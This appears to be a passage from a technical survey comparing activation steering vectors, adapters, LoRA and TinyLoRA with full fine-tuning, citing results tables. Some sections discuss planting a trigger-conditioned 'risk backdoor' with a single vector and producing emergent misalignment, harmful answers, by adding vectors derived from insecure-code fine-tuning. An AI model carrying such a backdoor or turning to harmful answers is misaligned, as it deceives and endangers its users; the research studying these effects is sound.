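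W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u δ)].

The two brackets have the same form, except that W_g δ replaces ΔW_g h and W_u δ replaces ΔW_u h. Steering before the block can therefore approximate the effect of changing W_g and W_u if a single δ makes both new terms close to the ones they replace. Steering has no separate term to match ΔW_d m, the effect of changing the down-projection.

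It may still produce that effect in another way. Adila and Cooper point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that this requires ΔW_d m to be an output that some δ can produce, for every token. For one token, this condition may rule out very little. In Llama 3 8B, W_d has 14,336 columns and only 4,096 rows, so its columns can span the whole output space. The harder problem is that the required δ changes from token to token.

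A block with a single hidden unit shows this. Let φ be ReLU and let all three weights be 1, so the block turns a positive number h into h². Raising the down-projection weight by 10% adds 0.1h² to the output, which is 0.1 at h = 1 and 0.9 at h = 3. Adding δ before the block changes the output by about 2hδ, so to match the weight change, δ has to be about 0.05 at h = 1 and 0.15 at h = 3. If δ is added after the block, it has to be 0.1 and 0.9. In either place, a fixed δ can match the weight change for one of these inputs but not both.

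An adapter, a small trained module that computes a different δ for each activation, can match all the terms above, including ΔW_d m, if it is flexible enough and acts after the MLP block. But the skip connection carries the residual stream, including attention's output, around the MLP block. An adapter that changes only the MLP block's output doesn't change this path, so it misses what fine-tuning does to attention.

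Adila and colleagues found that in a small Llama model, the length of the MLP block's output vector was only 40% to 70% of the length of the layer's whole output, depending on the layer. They conclude that the best place for an adapter is after the skip connection, where the MLP output has joined the rest of the stream. Their evidence supports this only indirectly, because they measured the size of the outputs, not the size of the changes that fine-tuning makes to them.

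A fixed vector v has the same effect in the last two places, because adding it to the MLP output before the skip connection gives the same sum as adding it afterwards. Adila and colleagues note that this is true of any addition whose form is unrestricted. The places differ only in what an adapter can take as input. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the MLP output is zero for every token, so an adapter that takes only this output as input has to add the same vector every time. An adapter after the skip connection still receives the rest of the stream, so the vector it adds can vary with the stream.

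Even an adapter after the skip connection can't always imitate one applied to the MLP output alone, because its input is the sum of the MLP output and the rest of the stream, which it may be unable to separate. If the two occupy separate subspaces, a linear adapter after the skip connection can isolate the MLP output and copy any linear adapter applied only to that output. If the subspaces overlap, the copy is usually only approximate.

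### How close adapters and fixed vectors come

The adapter that Adila and colleagues propose replaces the activation h at the end of every layer with

h + W₂φ(W₁h),

where W₁ reduces the activation to a few numbers and W₂ expands them again. Without φ, this is a LoRA update to a matrix that leaves its input unchanged. They compared adapters of rank 8 with full fine-tuning in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The six tests covered reading, common sense, science, mathematics and nested lists of operations. The adapters' average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although they had only about 0.04% as many parameters as the model.

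These adapters add a different vector to each token, so the result is only weak evidence about fixed vectors. Adila and colleagues also trained one fixed vector per layer, and rank-1 adapters. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning over the six tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Fixed vector per layer | Rank-1 adapter | Rank-8 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
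| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Fixed vectors came fairly close to full fine-tuning but fell short in every model. The individual tests suggest two reasons. On yes/no questions about a passage, Gemma's fixed vectors were 9.1 points below full fine-tuning, while its rank-1 adapters were only 0.2 points below, so letting the strength vary with the input made up almost the whole difference. On nested lists, Qwen's fixed vectors were 11.8 points below and its rank-1 adapters 13.5 points below, but its rank-8 adapters were only 3.1 points below. Qwen seems to have needed more directions for this task, not just a variable strength.

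Adila and colleagues averaged five runs for fixed vectors and adapters but ran full fine-tuning only once per model and test, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. The rank-8 adapters did better than LoRA in both 1-billion-parameter models, but in Qwen they scored 0.9 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA scored 0.8 points above it.

The adapters also performed well outside these tests. When Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, the adapters gave it a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo within 0.15 points of full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, they raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 10.2% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

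Sinii and colleagues found a similar pattern for fixed vectors trained with reinforcement learning. Where these vectors fell short of full fine-tuning, LoRA usually closed the gap. The researchers attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream.

A model can match a fine-tuned model's accuracy without copying its activations. Adila and Cooper computed the exact shift from each activation of the original model to the corresponding one in the fine-tuned model. Adding these shifts reproduces the fine-tuned model perfectly, but computing them requires already having that model. The shifts lay close to a few directions. But when they were replaced with the best linear function of the activation, the next-token probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than those of ReFT, an earlier kind of trained adapter. Linear adapters trained directly on the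 tasks did much better, so they may have solved the tasks differently.

### What each method can do that the other cannot

Steering and fine-tuning can also produce different functions. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a toy layer that computes x + F(x), where x passes along the skip connection and F stands for the MLP block. If x is a single number and F is ReLU, the layer returns 2x for positive x and x for negative x.

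Suppose fine-tuning can change only the weight w on F, and steering is a linear adapter that multiplies the layer's output by β. A fixed vector instead adds a constant c.

| Method | Output | For positive x | For negative x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | x + wF(x) | (1 + w)x | x |
| Linear adapter | β(x + F(x)) | 2βx | βx |
| Both | β(x + wF(x)) | β(1 + w)x | βx |
| Fixed vector | x + F(x) + c | 2x + c | x + c |

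Fine-tuning can make the layer return x for every x by setting w to 0. The adapter can't do this, because its output is always twice as steep for positive x as for negative x. The adapter can triple the output for every x, but fine-tuning can't, because changing w doesn't affect the output when x is negative.

Fine-tuning and the adapter together can produce functions that neither can produce alone. With w = −2 and β = −1, the layer returns −(x − 2F(x)), which is the absolute value of x, so it maps both 2 and −2 to 2. Fine-tuning alone would leave −2 unchanged, and the adapter alone would give the two outputs opposite signs.

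In this example, the fixed vector returns c at x = 0, while fine-tuning and the linear adapter return 0 for any values of w and β. A fixed vector is therefore not simply a weaker version of a linear adapter without a bias.

The example exaggerates the difference because F has only one unit. With a second unit that computes ReLU(−x), the MLP block could reconstruct x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and fine-tuning alone could produce the absolute value. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on fine-tuning applies only if F can't represent x itself. A real MLP block has thousands of units, so the practical benefit of combining the two methods has to be measured in experiments.

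Adila and colleagues therefore trained LoRA updates and adapters together. Without any restriction, the two largely learned the same directions. Early in training, both respond to the same errors, and the activations they read vary mainly along similar directions. To prevent this, the researchers removed from the adapter's output every direction that the LoRA update could already produce:

W₂ → (I − VVᵀ)W₂

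Here I is the identity matrix, and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the outputs of the LoRA matrix B.

The tests covered three tasks in each of three models. The restricted combination was the sole best method in three of the nine cases, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and tied for best in two. In Llama 3.2 1B, LoRA alone scored 64.3% on a test of common sense and the combination scored 59.3% with a similar number of trained parameters, although both scores varied by more than four points between runs. The algebra shows that the combination can express more, but these results are only weak evidence that real models benefit from it.

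### Turning a LoRA update into a steering vector

If a small weight change acts approximately like a vector, a researcher should be able to fine-tune a model first and compute the vector from the result. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do this with LoRA updates. They multiply the update by a strength s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 is the fine-tuned one. For an input x, the activation at the chosen layer is then

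h′(x, s) = h(x) + s · g(x) + r(x, s),

where g(x) is the derivative of the activation with respect to s, taken at s = 0, and r is the error from treating the effect as a straight line. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. The term s · g(x) looks like steering, except that g depends on the input. To remove this dependence, Kunda and colleagues average g over M sample inputs:

v = (1/M) Σₘ g(xₘ)

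For a single matrix, g is ΔWh, and its average is ΔWμ. In the two-coordinate example with q = (1, 1), this gives the steering vector (0, 2). For a whole layer, g also includes the response of the non-linear functions.

The method makes two errors. The first comes from ignoring curvature in s, and its size is at most

‖r(x, s)‖ ≤ ½s² Σᵢ max |∂²h′ᵢ/∂s²|.

The sum runs over the coordinates of the activation, and each maximum is over strengths between 0 and s. The error is at most half the squared strength times the total curvature. If the limit on the curvature stays the same, doubling the strength quadruples the bound, so the approximation is most reliable for weak steering.

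The second error comes from using one average for all inputs. Kunda and colleagues prove that

(1/M) Σₘ ‖g(xₘ) − v‖² ≤ L²Q²/2.

L is the largest distance between any two sample inputs, and Q is an upper limit on how fast g changes with the input. A vector replaces the weight update well if the inputs are similar, or if the update affects different inputs in much the same way.

This bound can be much larger than the true error. In the example with q = (1, 1), the average squared error is 1 and the bound is 4. With q = (0, 1), the update matches the vector exactly on both inputs, yet the bound is 2. A small bound therefore guarantees a good approximation, but a large bound doesn't rule one out. Both bounds apply only to the activations at one layer, where a small error can still change the next token.

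This method extends easily to several behaviours. Each LoRA update gets its own strength and vector, and the vectors are added together. The sum leaves out interactions, such as an effect that appears only when two updates are active together. Kunda and colleagues try to capture these with HeRD-Merging, a method for combining LoRA updates. It adds a small correction matrix for each combination of behaviours and limits the corrections to keep the curvature and the variation between inputs low.

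They tested the method on three styles of writing: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. They trained a LoRA update for each style, computed the vectors, and generated 100 answers for every combination of styles. A classifier checked whether each answer contained the intended styles. Across three models, with steering at one layer, the vectors had an average success rate of 46.4%, or 42.6% without the correction matrices. The best competing steering method reached 30.3%, and difference-in-means vectors reached 27.4%. These averages pool single styles with combinations of two and three, so they do not show how much less effective a vector becomes when it is combined with others.

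The table compares the vectors with the combined LoRA updates themselves, as average success rates in percent.

| Model | Difference-in-means, one layer | First-order vector, one layer | First-order vectors, all layers | Combined LoRA updates, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 24.5 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.2 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

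Most of the advantage over other steering methods comes from Qwen, where the one-layer vector beat the best competitor by 39.3 points, compared with 3.3 in Mistral and 0.7 in Gemma.

The last two columns are the fairest test of whether the vectors can replace the weight changes, because both use LoRA updates trained at all layers. In Qwen, the vectors' success rate came within about 11 points of the updates'. In Mistral and Gemma, the vectors succeeded only about half as often as the updates. The all-layer vectors did worst on analogies, which they produced in 0.3% of the relevant answers in both models, compared with 76.0% in Mistral and 61.5% in Gemma for the combined updates.

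Kunda and colleagues do not measure how much of this gap comes from curvature and how much from averaging over inputs. Analogies may be especially hard for a fixed vector because each answer needs a comparison that suits its question. But Qwen's all-layer vectors produced analogies in 66.0% of the relevant answers, so fixed vectors can produce them. Whether a fixed vector can replace the weight update also depends on how the model's layers respond to the vector.

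## What fine-tuning learns and how much of it a vector reproduces

A rank-64 LoRA update has far more freedom than a fixed vector because it has 64 directions whose strengths can vary from token to token. How well a vector can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning depends on how much of this freedom fine-tuning uses, which is very little for some narrow tasks.

### One direction out of sixty-four

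Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied tasks in which a model learns something not stated in its training data. For example, the data may contain only distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, yet after training the model can name the city. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the clues are scattered across the training data and none is in the question. The table lists the four tasks, all of which used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

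| Task | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choices that always favour risk, or always safety, without labels | Does the model say it is inclined to risk or to safety? |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a code name | Which city is it, and what is true of it? |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a code name | What does the function do, in words or code? |
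| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is in the prompt, safe ones otherwise | Does the model report that it has a backdoor? |

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA updates on the MLP blocks of all layers or on the down-projection of a single layer. On the tasks involving risky and safe choices, an update at layer 22 alone worked as well as one at every layer. On the functions and locations tasks, single-layer updates produced some out-of-context reasoning, but all-layer updates produced almost none. The researchers suspect that the larger updates overfitted the training data.

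They then recorded the vector that a single-layer update added to the output at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of added vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The update therefore used essentially one direction on both texts, although it had 64 available.

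This doesn't show that the update is constant. The researchers plotted absolute values of the cosine, which don't show whether two added vectors point in the same or opposite directions, or how long they are. A rank-one update, which adds (q · h)p, would produce the same plot however much q · h varied.

To test whether a constant vector could reproduce the LoRA update's effect, Wang and colleagues extracted one vector from the update's outputs, scaled it to their average length, and added it to the original model. On the functions task, the extracted vectors also produced out-of-context reasoning, but less of it and with more variation between runs. Vectors trained directly did better, and they matched or beat the LoRA updates on the three tasks without a backdoor.

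These trained vectors were constant only in a limited sense. For functions and locations, the program added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the programmer supplied part of the condition for when it applied. Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP output after the vector is added, so the shift in the residual stream varies somewhat between tokens.

The vectors were only sometimes readable. Multiplying the vector for safe choices by the unembedding matrix gave "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce" among the top ten tokens. The Tokyo vector gave fragments such as "teger" and "URI". An obvious candidate for a location vector is the average activation on the real name minus the activation on the code name. This difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Vectors trained from different random seeds also had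 low cosine similarity with each other.

Different vectors can serve the same purpose here too, though probably not every direction works. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained three mutually perpendicular vectors for mathematics, one after another, at each of two middle layers, and each vector performed worse than the one before it.

### A condition without a conditional vector

In the backdoor task, the model has to choose the risky option only when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues found that a trained vector made the model do this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind as those in training. This is surprising because the program adds the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger.

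Their tentative explanation is that the query produced by the vector matches the trigger's key. The last token then attends more to the trigger, and the content it copies from there makes risky output more likely. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches, so the vector has little effect.

To check this, the researchers replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the unsteered model's. The trigger stopped working when they did this in all layers. This is the exception to the finding from refusal experiments that attention patterns matter little for steering.

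The backdoor task nevertheless failed as a test of out-of-context reasoning. Neither LoRA nor the vector enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, and both scored below the original model. Since LoRA also failed, the result doesn't show whether a vector is too simple for such a task.

### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in the same direction on text about naval history as on the training data, a researcher should be able to detect the training topic from unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 models fine-tuned from seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six had learned to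 keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. Each average estimates the part of the change from fine-tuning that is the same across texts.

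They then interpreted the average in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt that makes the model output a related token. For the cat model, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the training data contained only numbers. Second, they added the average as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about a method for making cakes.

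To avoid judging the traces by eye, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 work out what each model had been trained on. When GPT-5 had the traces and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general topic in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no traces. It got most of the specific details right in 30% of cases with the traces and 1% without them.

These results show that the constant part exists and carries information about the topic, but not that it can replace the training. The researchers added the vector to a model that was already fine-tuned, so they were exaggerating something the model had already learned.

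Minder and colleagues think the constant part is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this on three models trained on false facts. In each activation, they replaced the component along the average difference with its value in the original model. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models, so the component had been helping there. On ordinary web text, loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the component had been making their predictions worse. Loss rose slightly in the Gemma model, but replacing components along other directions also raised it, so that result is hard to interpret.

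If overfitting to one topic causes the trace, more varied training data should remove it. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name the topic. The Llama model lost its trace with the smallest addition of web texts, but it also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models' learning suffered much less, which suggests that a model can learn facts without a large constant shift.

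Broad training on conversations, the kind that turns a base model into a chat model, left little or no trace of an added vector. The idea that fine-tuning amounts to adding a vector therefore has good support only for narrow training data. Many of the models in which researchers have found such vectors were trained on narrow data.

### Behaviour that spreads beyond its training data

Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of broad effects from narrow data. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) review earlier work that produced this effect with rank-one LoRA updates. They then asked whether they could produce it without changing the original model's weights, by adding the average difference in activations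 between the fine-tuned model and the original.

In all six open models tested, adding a vector from a version fine-tuned on insecure code could make the original model give harmful answers. On one set of harmful requests, the original Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers. It gave them 19.8% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 23.3% of the time with the vector alone. The vector produced a higher rate than fine-tuning in every model and on both sets of requests. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

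A higher rate of harmful answers than the fine-tuned model's is also a sign that the vector is not a faithful copy. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning lowered the rate on the first set from 2.2% to 0.6%, while the vector raised it to 20.5%. The reported rates come from vectors longer than the shift that fine-tuning caused. At the length of that shift, the Qwen vector produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time, and when the researchers made it too long, the text became incoherent. The fine-tuned models also tended to put code in answers that didn't need it, and the steered models did this much less. The vector seems to isolate and amplify one part of what the model learned.

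Emergent misalignment originally meant harmful answers to open-ended questions, and a model with this problem may still refuse a directly harmful request. Cao and colleagues tested directly harmful requests, so their high scores could also come from a vector that mostly weakened refusal.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied a milder effect, in which a model correctly describes a habit it learned from examples. They trained one model to take financial risks, another to write insecure code, and a third to get its conversation partner to say "ring" or "spring". They then asked questions such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. The table gives the percentage of answers that described the trained habit.

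| Intervention | Financial risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A rank-one update always pushes along a single line, so a vector can copy its direction. The more surprising result is that a fixed strength was nearly enough to reproduce the update's effect.

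There was no sign of a general direction for self-knowledge. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model on financial risk and, separately, on insecure code, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. With one habit's vector applied, only 10% to 22% of the model's answers to questions about the other habit were self-aware. It is also unclear how much self-knowledge the questions require. Many can be answered with the name of the trained habit, so a vector that only makes words like "risk" or "insecure" more probable would produce answers that count as self-aware.

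### One vector per layer for mathematics

A vector can produce a tendency such as caution by pushing every answer in the same direction. Different mathematics problems require different steps, so solving them is a harder test of what a fixed vector can reproduce.

Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 or 64 answers, and a checker gave each a reward r. The training step weighted each answer by its advantage,

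a = r − b,

where b is the average reward for that problem. If 16 of 64 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, then b = 0.25. Training makes the right answers more probable with weight 0.75 and the wrong ones less probable with weight 0.25. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

The experiments compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with rank-4 LoRA updates to the down-projection of every layer. The datasets were GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight sampled answers to each of 500 test problems.

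| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
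| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors scored five to seven points below full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-Math and the base version of Llama. In the Instruct version of Llama, they matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K and scored 1.6 points lower on MATH, a difference too small to mean much on a 500-problem test. In the smallest general model, both vectors and LoRA beat full fine-tuning on MATH. Sinii and colleagues think training so few parameters limited overfitting.

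LoRA closed most of the gap in Qwen2.5-Math, but in the base version of Llama it remained two to three points behind. Its advantage over the vectors may come from its finer control or from having many more trained parameters, and this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. In Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA trained 4 × (4,096 + 14,336) × 32 parameters, or about 2.4 million, which is 18 times as many as the vectors had.

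Vectors trained on one math dataset also improved accuracy on another. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, vectors trained on GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH from 1.5% to 48.7%, compared with 40.8% for full fine-tuning. Vectors trained on MATH raised accuracy on GSM8K from 0.6% to 69.6%.

Sinii and colleagues read their results as evidence that a vector can only amplify what the network already contains. But they adopt this as a working assumption from the start, so the results in the table can't also prove it. The carry-over between datasets is better support, because the vectors helped with a kind of problem they weren't trained on. It also suggests that the starting score of 0.6% on school problems understates the model's skill, since a few vectors trained on other problems are unlikely to have added the missing skill. The untrained model probably often failed to finish with an answer that the checker could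 recognise.

### How thirteen numbers change seven billion

Morris and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with 13 numbers. These numbers control a kind of LoRA update called TinyLoRA. They don't form a steering vector, which would need far more of them. A TinyLoRA update is built in four steps.

1. Split each weight matrix W into its main directions with a singular value decomposition, and keep only the strongest r of them. This gives three fixed matrices, U, Σ and V. Morris and colleagues use r = 2.
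2. Add UΣRVᵀ to W, where R is a small r × r matrix. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of R, which for r = 2 means four numbers per matrix.
3. Replace R with a sum of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u, each multiplied by one trained number, so that W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ. With u = 1, each weight matrix needs a single trained number.
4. Let several weight matrices share the same number.

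Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. With 13 trained numbers, each number serves about 15 matrices.

Training a single number can change every weight in a matrix. For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). W stretches the direction (1, 1) the most, by a factor of 3. Keeping only that direction leaves a matrix with 1.5 in every entry. If the random factor is 1 and the trained number is 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to each entry of W, so W′ has the rows (2.15, 1.15) and (1.15, 2.15). The input (1, 1) now gives (3.3, 3.3) instead of (3, 3), and the input (1, −1) still gives (1, −1).

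The trained number sets the strength of a direction that the matrix already amplifies. With r = 2, the random matrix also mixes the two strongest directions. In the real model, the 13 numbers change nearly every entry of all 196 matrices, which make up most of its 7.6 billion weights. The update takes 26 bytes to describe because the model's own weights and the fixed random matrices supply everything else.

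Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on GSM8K for three passes, sampling four answers per problem and rewarding exact matches. Training one parameter raised accuracy by about 4 points, training 13 raised it by 15 points, and training 120 brought it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with a million or more.

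They then trained on harder problems and tested on six sets, including GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and two American mathematics competitions. Some of the results are below, in percent.

| Model | Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH selection | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 0 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 252 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 45.0 |
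| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 3.1 billion | 87.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

In the larger model, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. In the smaller model, training 16 numbers produced only 29%. Morris and colleagues saw the same trend across the Qwen2.5 family, where larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to full fine-tuning. They suggest that very large models may need only a few trained numbers for many tasks.

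The untrained 7-billion-parameter model starts at 88.2% in this table, but it started at 76% in the first experiment. Morris and colleagues took the table's untrained and fully fine-tuned results from Zeng and colleagues' *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), whose training set-up and prompt format they also adopted. They don't explain the 12-point gap. The most likely cause is a difference in the prompt or in how answers were marked, since the model and the test are the same.

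### Why supervised training needs more

Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by the information the model has to absorb under each method. In supervised training, the loss counts every token of a worked solution equally. It doesn't separate the tokens that matter for getting the answer right from those that only reflect the writer's phrasing, so training uses the model's few trainable numbers to fit both.

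In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the rewards. A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the rewards for four answers to a problem carry at most four bits. The text of the answers varies between samples, but features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many samples, leaving a weak but clean signal about what makes an answer correct.

The total amount of information can't be the whole explanation, because both methods supply far more than the update can store. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so three passes with four answers each supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, while 13 numbers at 16 bits each can hold only 208 bits. The explanation must also depend on how much of the signal is useful. Supervised training with 13 numbers still gained 7 points, about half as much as reinforcement learning.

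The methods also differ in where the training text came from. Supervised training used solutions from the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on text generated by the model itself.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide some evidence that this matters. They first trained a teacher model with ordinary reinforcement learning. A student with a TinyLoRA update then wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied a training signal for every token. On mathematics, this gave training rewards about 10% higher than training the same update directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. A signal for every token carries much more information than one reward per answer, but a tiny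 update can still learn from it, at least when the student trains on text it wrote itself.

Zhu and colleagues also extended the result beyond mathematics to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. Their compressed students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy.

### Skill, answer format or familiar problems

A large gain in test score from training a few numbers may reflect the test more than the model's reasoning. Before that training, the model may have been able to solve the problems but presented its answers badly, or its original training may have included similar problems.

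The evidence that format matters is strong. On GSM8K, training 13 numbers added 15 points to a starting score of 76%, but only 3.6 points to a starting score of 88.2%. If changing the prompt and marking can add 12 points without training, most of the 15-point gain in the first experiment could have come from the same source. With about 100 trained numbers, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% in one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, below the 76% their table reports for the same model untrained. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that just starting the answer with "To" added 10 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

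Format probably doesn't explain everything. The ten points from "To" were well under half the gain from full fine-tuning. In the table with the higher starting score, where there was less to gain from format on GSM8K, 13 numbers still added 10 points on the MATH selection and nearly 25 on one of the competitions. These gains are less certain than they look, because the untrained scores come from another research group.

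Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only its style, particularly by making answers longer. Some changes in style, such as putting the final number where the checker looks for it, raise the score without helping the model solve anything. Others, such as writing out more intermediate steps, can let the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, which is a real improvement even if it had the ability all along. Larger updates produced both longer answers and higher rewards, but this doesn't show that the length caused the improvement.

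As for familiar problems, a tiny update at least can't have memorised them during fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy can drop from training problems to new problems of the same kind. If the update takes C bits to describe, there are m training problems and the model writes n answers to each, then with probability at least 1 − δ the drop is at most

(1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

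For 208 bits, 7,500 problems, δ = 0.05 and a large n, this comes to about 10 percentage points. For a LoRA update with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the same formula allows a drop of about 4,700 points, which guarantees nothing because a drop can't exceed 100 points.

The proof assumes that the original model was fixed independently of the training problems, so the guarantee does not hold if those problems were in the model's original training data. A small update therefore rules out memorisation during fine-tuning, but not during the original training.

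The evidence of earlier exposure is mostly indirect, and it concerns Qwen. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same accuracy. With fewer than five numbers, Llama barely improved. With 100, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 60%, compared with 74% for the Qwen model of that size. They say this may fit observations that Qwen's original training data included similar problems, and cite *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 paper on contaminated data by Wu and colleagues. They also mention differences in architecture and training as possible reasons, and their experiments can't show which explanation is right.

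Problems that only Qwen saw in training can't explain the Llama results. Sinii and colleagues' vectors raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K by 21 points, the same gain as full fine-tuning. But Llama may have seen similar problems too, and some of its gain may also come from formatting.

Both objections weaken the claim that a few numbers can improve a model's reasoning. They are still compatible with the view that small updates select what a model already contains, because remembered solutions and the habit of answering in the right format are both in the weights before the update. An experimenter could test the reasoning claim by using problems written after the model's initial training ended, giving the original model the best available prompt, and grading answers by their content wherever they appear in the text. Any gain from the 13 numbers would then be much harder to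 attribute to format or memory.

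## Editing the weights directly

Fine-tuning finds new weights by gradient descent. A weight edit computes them instead, which requires a theory of what the chosen weights do. ROME is based on the theory that the down-projection of an MLP block stores facts as key-value pairs, where the key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value encodes information about that subject.

### Choosing the layer

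*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses causal tracing to find the right MLP block. This method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the answer "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the fact.

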